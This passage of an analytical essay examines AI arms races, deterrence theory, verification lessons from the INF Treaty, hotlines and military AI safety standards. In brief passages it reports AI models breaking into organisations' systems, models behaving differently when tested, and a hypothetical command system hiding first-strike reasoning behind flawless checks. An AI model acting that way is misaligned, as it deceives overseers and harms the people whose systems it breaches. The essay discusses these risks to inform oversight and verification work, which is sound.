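Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would disperse and harden its data centres, improve its intelligence gathering and keep up in AI, so that neither feared sudden defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry.

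Mazarr's proposal depends heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country can take control. If he is wrong, a country whose rival had well-protected laboratories would have lost its best chance to stop that rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how fast AI will improve itself, a question deterrence theory can't answer.

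In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether states should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice for each state, whatever its rival does.

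Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs leave out the dangers of racing, such as loss of control, preventive war and less effective safety research. They also doubt that the winner would dominate the loser. If these considerations take 1.5 points from any state that races, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Racing against a racing rival is worth 0.5, which is still better than the 0 for holding back while the rival races. The game is now Jervis's Stag Hunt, and restraint is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to hold back too.

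The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the change from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt matters because reassurance may be enough to produce cooperation in a Stag Hunt, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma it is useless unless something also changes the payoffs. The two philosophers accept that racing might be justified against a rival certain to race, but they think no state can be certain of this, and that each state's conduct influences the other's. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with "carefully crafted deterrence measures", so they give deterrence a smaller role than Hendrycks does.

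### What the borrowers cited and kept

*Racing to the Precipice* has seven references, all to work on AI, its risks or dangerous knowledge. None is about deterrence or actual arms races. *Superintelligence Strategy* has 52 references. It cites Herman Kahn, whose escalation ladder it adapts, and James Fearon, a political scientist known for explaining why rational states fight costly wars. It does not cite Schelling, Jervis, Posen or *Racing to the Precipice*. Hendrycks and colleagues also thank Iskander Rehman of RAND, so they were in touch with at least one of the scholars who soon criticised them.

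The exchange has drawn more security scholars into the subject. Fearon and Jane Vaynman, both of whom *Superintelligence Strategy* cites, contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that brings together experts on AI and on international relations. MIRI also drew on security scholarship, basing its seven conditions for successful deterrence partly on earlier work by Mazarr. MIRI's agreement with RAND about red lines and credibility is therefore not fully independent, though much of MIRI's evidence comes from how developers train and improve models.

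The distinction between denial and punishment applied well to AI because it depends only on what a state stands to lose. The escalation ladder applied less well, because Kahn's rungs included acts an opponent could usually see, such as mobilising troops, while MAIM starts with covert attacks on software. Johnson had warned that rivals might not agree on how serious such attacks are.

Deterrence also requires a promise that a state will be safe if it stops, and this promise became much weaker when AI safety researchers borrowed the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare acceptable AI projects. But a government that abandons its own superintelligence project also needs to know that its rival has done the same, and they rely on inspections for much of that assurance.

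Some of these conditions have disappeared as the term has spread. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper at a major machine-learning conference, calls MAIM a "prominent example" of military AI arms control, which it defines as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous military uses of AI. MAIM could lead to such a framework, but two states could practise its simplest form without ever negotiating. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that people working on AI read Cold War debates on mutual vulnerability and escalation, provided they do so in a "discerning and discriminating fashion".

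## What could each field still take from the other?

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development that rival companies and countries would all follow. Arms control specialists have studied agreements between rivals since about 1960, so alignment researchers now have a practical reason to read their work. Stability researchers could learn how to test AI systems from alignment researchers, who study the commercial models that armed forces have begun to use.

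### A request for tools

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement does not call for a pause or mention any arms control agreement, though one signatory compared the AI race to a nuclear chain reaction.

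Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI now does much of the work of building AI, and suggests a coordinated slowdown. Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that states can learn to monitor complex technologies. Anthropic conceded that this had taken decades, and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Scientific American called the proposal short on specifics.

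### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz, describes the two missiles as externally identical. The Soviet Union might therefore have kept SS-20s in canisters declared as SS-25s, and neither side wanted foreign inspectors taking its missiles apart.

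The inspectors told SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by measuring neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, and some pass through the wall of the missile's canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so a detector outside the canister gave different readings for the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that one warhead produced 100 counts a minute and three produced 300. A count of 100 normally varies by about 10 from minute to minute, so a few minutes of measurement would be enough to tell the missiles apart. The reading revealed little about how the warhead worked, which mattered to governments that expected spying as well as cheating.

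Inspectors don't have to check every missile. If five of 100 canisters held banned missiles, checking ten at random would find at least one about 42 per cent of the time. A second check of the same kind would raise the chance to about 66 per cent. A government with much to lose from exposure may not want to take that risk.

The detector could check only missiles that the Soviet Union had declared and let inspectors reach. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

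### Checking a slowdown in AI

An engineer at an AI company or chip maker could use the same approach to check a limit on training. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from outside, one training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. As with the two missiles, the engineer would look for a physical sign that distinguishes training from customer use without revealing secrets. Training has usually required heavy traffic between thousands of chips, so a device might measure the amount of traffic without reading its contents. But developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of that work resembles ordinary use. A developer trying to cheat could also spread the training over many smaller sites.

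Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring computing power only for military AI, to avoid burdening civilian research. They expect computing power to be a better guide to danger in military AI than in civilian AI, and propose studies to test this. However, a company may have trained a model at a civilian data centre long before any officer used it in a command post.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) relies more on people than on devices. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way, and under the INF Treaty, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators.

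Those evaluators check a company that invited them, whereas the factory inspectors were checking an adversary. Beijing has little reason to accept an American evaluator's word about an American company, and Washington is unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators. Military contracts make outside checks harder still. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in May the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight technology companies' AI on classified networks, where outsiders can see very little. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the most dangerous systems be certified by a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition. That body would still need a measurement that both governments trusted.

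### Hotlines and advance notice

Confidence-building measures require less of rivals than arms control does, because rivals share information without accepting limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and others that leading countries be more open about their military AI research. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) recounts that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

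The researchers who investigate such incidents could make the hotline more useful. Suppose a model broke into a Chinese ministry's network during a security test, as Claude models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. An American official would call to say it was an accident, but the Chinese official would know that a spy would say the same. Investigators on both sides could agree in advance on what evidence to provide, such as the model's instructions and a full record of its actions. A company could also deposit a sealed description of each planned test with a third party, to show later what it had meant to attack.

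An attacker could deposit a false plan too, and commercial or military secrecy would limit what investigators could share. Slow detection may be a bigger problem. Anthropic took months to discover the earliest of its intrusions, and a company can't use a hotline to report something it doesn't know about.

### How a rival reads a safety proposal

Stability researchers routinely ask how one side's protective step will look to the other, and alignment researchers could ask the same about their own proposals. The analysts at Fudan University noted that Anthropic proposed a slowdown three days after filing to go public, and released two powerful models five days after that. They also thought a pause would protect leading companies from new competitors. Some American analysts are just as suspicious of China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends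 to cheat" and expects Americans to obey.

Neither reading proves anything about motives, but a plan for mutual restraint has to work with people who hold such views. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, and he writes in his September essay that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That assurance may win support in Congress, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from it that the slowdown was meant to preserve the lead.

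Before publishing such a plan, its drafters could ask a specialist on Chinese strategy to write the most hostile plausible reading of it. They could then add commitments that anyone planning to cheat would be reluctant to make. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its rivals had to is more convincing than a statement of good intentions, because the evaluators may report the company's own failures. But neither step can resolve the conflict of interest if Washington wants to stay ahead and Beijing wants to catch up.

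### Testing particular models and conditions

The models in Payne's war games differed too much to support general claims about "AI", yet stability researchers often write as if every system were equally fast, opaque and brittle. An analyst can say more by testing the model a ministry plans to buy than by reasoning about AI in general.

For *AI and International Security*, OpenAI staff Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior security officials and scholars, and found that deep technical uncertainty made planning hard. Jack Shanahan told them that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

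Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one permanently behind in AI. If AI's benefits grow gradually with computing power, the weaker country would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a small increase in computing power could suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a stronger reason to attack first. A strategist can describe both cases but needs measurements from AI laboratories to judge which is more realistic. Pruet and colleagues also suggest tracking how much AI output a country can sustain and how fast it could redirect that capacity in an emergency.

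In another of their examples, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress, while navies would still be building missile submarines whose value depends on staying hidden.

OpenAI sells its models to governments, so it has an interest in presenting laboratories as an essential source of advice. Strategists who can run their own tests on public models would depend less on its advice.

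Government testers could also measure distribution shift directly, with stability scholars choosing the conditions. For a warning aid, these might include dispersed bombers, an unannounced exercise or a damaged radar. In the earlier example, the aid's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 per cent in quiet years to 1 per cent in a crisis. A thousand crisis scenes would produce about one false alarm at the lower rate and ten at the higher, so testers could easily tell the rates apart. Making the scenes realistic would be harder, because records of past crises are few and often secret, and an adversary that learns what the aid looks for may change its behaviour.

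### What tests can't yet establish

*Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, gives security specialists a useful account of these limits. The study drew on workshops with more than 300 people, and the Future of Life Institute funded it.

A test may not measure what its users think it measures. Doing well on a law school admissions test does not show that a model can practise law, and a model that can explain deterrence theory may still give bad advice in a crisis. Models can also succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one. Some behave differently when they are being tested. Missile inspectors did not have this problem, because an SS-20's neutron output did not depend on whether inspectors were present.

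Interpretability research may eventually reveal what a model is doing inside, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators flawless security checks and appears to advise restraint, while its hidden reasoning leads it to recommend a first strike. Inspectors therefore could not check compliance with a ban on models that are "prone to escalate", so negotiators should be wary of one. Inspectors could more easily check a rule about which networks a model may connect to, though even that would be difficult inside a secret command post.

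The federation defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. If AI raised each by a quarter, the total risk would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). The formula treats the three factors as separate, but the federation warns that weak oversight of a powerful AI system could turn the system itself into a threat.

It also recommends asking what evidence would count for or against a policy, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. The supporters of *Pacing the Frontier* could apply this to their own proposal by saying now which measurements would justify a slowdown. Otherwise, companies may still be arguing about the evidence when they need to act.

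### The case for AI researchers in arms control

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that arms control has made catastrophes less likely in the past by finding agreements that benefit both sides, but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for military AI. Models may escalate, deceive their supervisors or gradually take over decisions from people, and nobody has good tools for verifying that an adversary has dealt with these dangers. They conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing such tools.

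Some authors want researchers to work on verification, cooperation between adversaries, and detecting a slow loss of human control. They also suggest that states might insist that their adversaries keep people in charge of weapons, because even a hostile officer may be less dangerous than a fully autonomous system.

Fujimoto and Benz discuss several objections to arms control. Inspections can expose military weaknesses. Some scholars think arms control makes war more likely by disturbing the balance of power, and others think it is futile because it leaves the underlying conflicts in place. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, partly because so many governments and companies do research with both civilian and military uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, since software is intangible and changes quickly. They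 also acknowledge that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and that if agreements are too dangerous for now, states should develop AI cautiously and keep talking. Urgency doesn't make verification possible, so this reply doesn't answer the main objection. But the research could be worthwhile even if no treaty is near. American and Soviet scientists, for example, discussed missile defences for years before their governments limited them.

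It is less clear that AI researchers should lead. They know how to test models, but they often don't know what a government needs to keep secret or what would persuade it to sign an agreement. The epistemic community that Adler described included strategists who knew these things, and AI researchers would need similar partners.

### Nuclear comparisons

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call the parallels between AI and the nuclear arms race largely unfounded, partly because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

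Fujimoto and Benz accept that companies lead AI development, and that AI needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons and changes much faster. They still use the nuclear comparison, partly because it offers the longest record of verified agreements between superpowers and partly because AI researchers already understand it. The second reason is weak, because researchers' familiarity with the comparison doesn't make it a good one.

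Arms control can cover technologies that aren't weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, limited radars as well as missiles. But each verification method has to be judged separately for AI. Random inspection can work for anything inspectors can count, including chips, but AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that inspectors can use to detect a warhead.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match in some ways, but a discouraging one, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. Kritski and Almeida cite the convention as proof that scientists and governments can establish a global norm, and it may have deterred many other states.

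### Closer ties with the military

In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. People with these concerns may not want alignment researchers to work more closely with defence ministries. A researcher who learns why a targeting system fails also shows its developers how to improve it. If the project is secret, other researchers can't check the results. A rival government may also stop seeing safety researchers as independent, which would make them less useful as go-betweens.

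This objection applies most strongly to work that depends on military data or money. Researchers can study public models, design ways to monitor chips and draft hotline procedures without either. They can also meet foreign colleagues outside government, as scientists did at the Pugwash conferences, which Fujimoto and Benz recommend as an example. Staying away also has a downside, because armed forces may buy the same models and test them less carefully.

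### Stricter standards from defence engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly worry that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and weakened them. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. In their account, society decides through democratic debate how much risk to accept, and engineers then have to show that the system meets that limit. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit itself, which gives developers too much say over how much risk is acceptable. A defence official who recognises the term "safety case" may approve a system that would fail the older standard.

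One older standard uses safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety system may fail when needed. The table shows the highest failure rate allowed at each level and the calculated number of consecutive tests a system would have to pass to give 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit.

| Level | Highest failure rate | Tests passed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
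| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

In Payne's 14 games with Claude Sonnet 4, the model never reached all-out nuclear war. By the same calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, so this record would not meet even the standard's lowest level. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and nobody can create 30,000 realistic nuclear crises for testing. Applying the standard strictly might therefore rule out language models in missile warning.

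Khlaaf and Myers West criticise a Pentagon task force for judging models by their general capabilities instead of testing them for a specific military use. They don't show that an alignment test has led an armed force to approve an unsafe system. They also say that alignment work is about a system's intent and not the hazards it creates. But a badly chosen objective can create a hazard, for example by making a warning aid raise constant false alarms. Alignment tests can reveal such faults before anyone relies on the system. Procurement officials could therefore use these tests to reject systems, and still require a conventional safety case before approving one.
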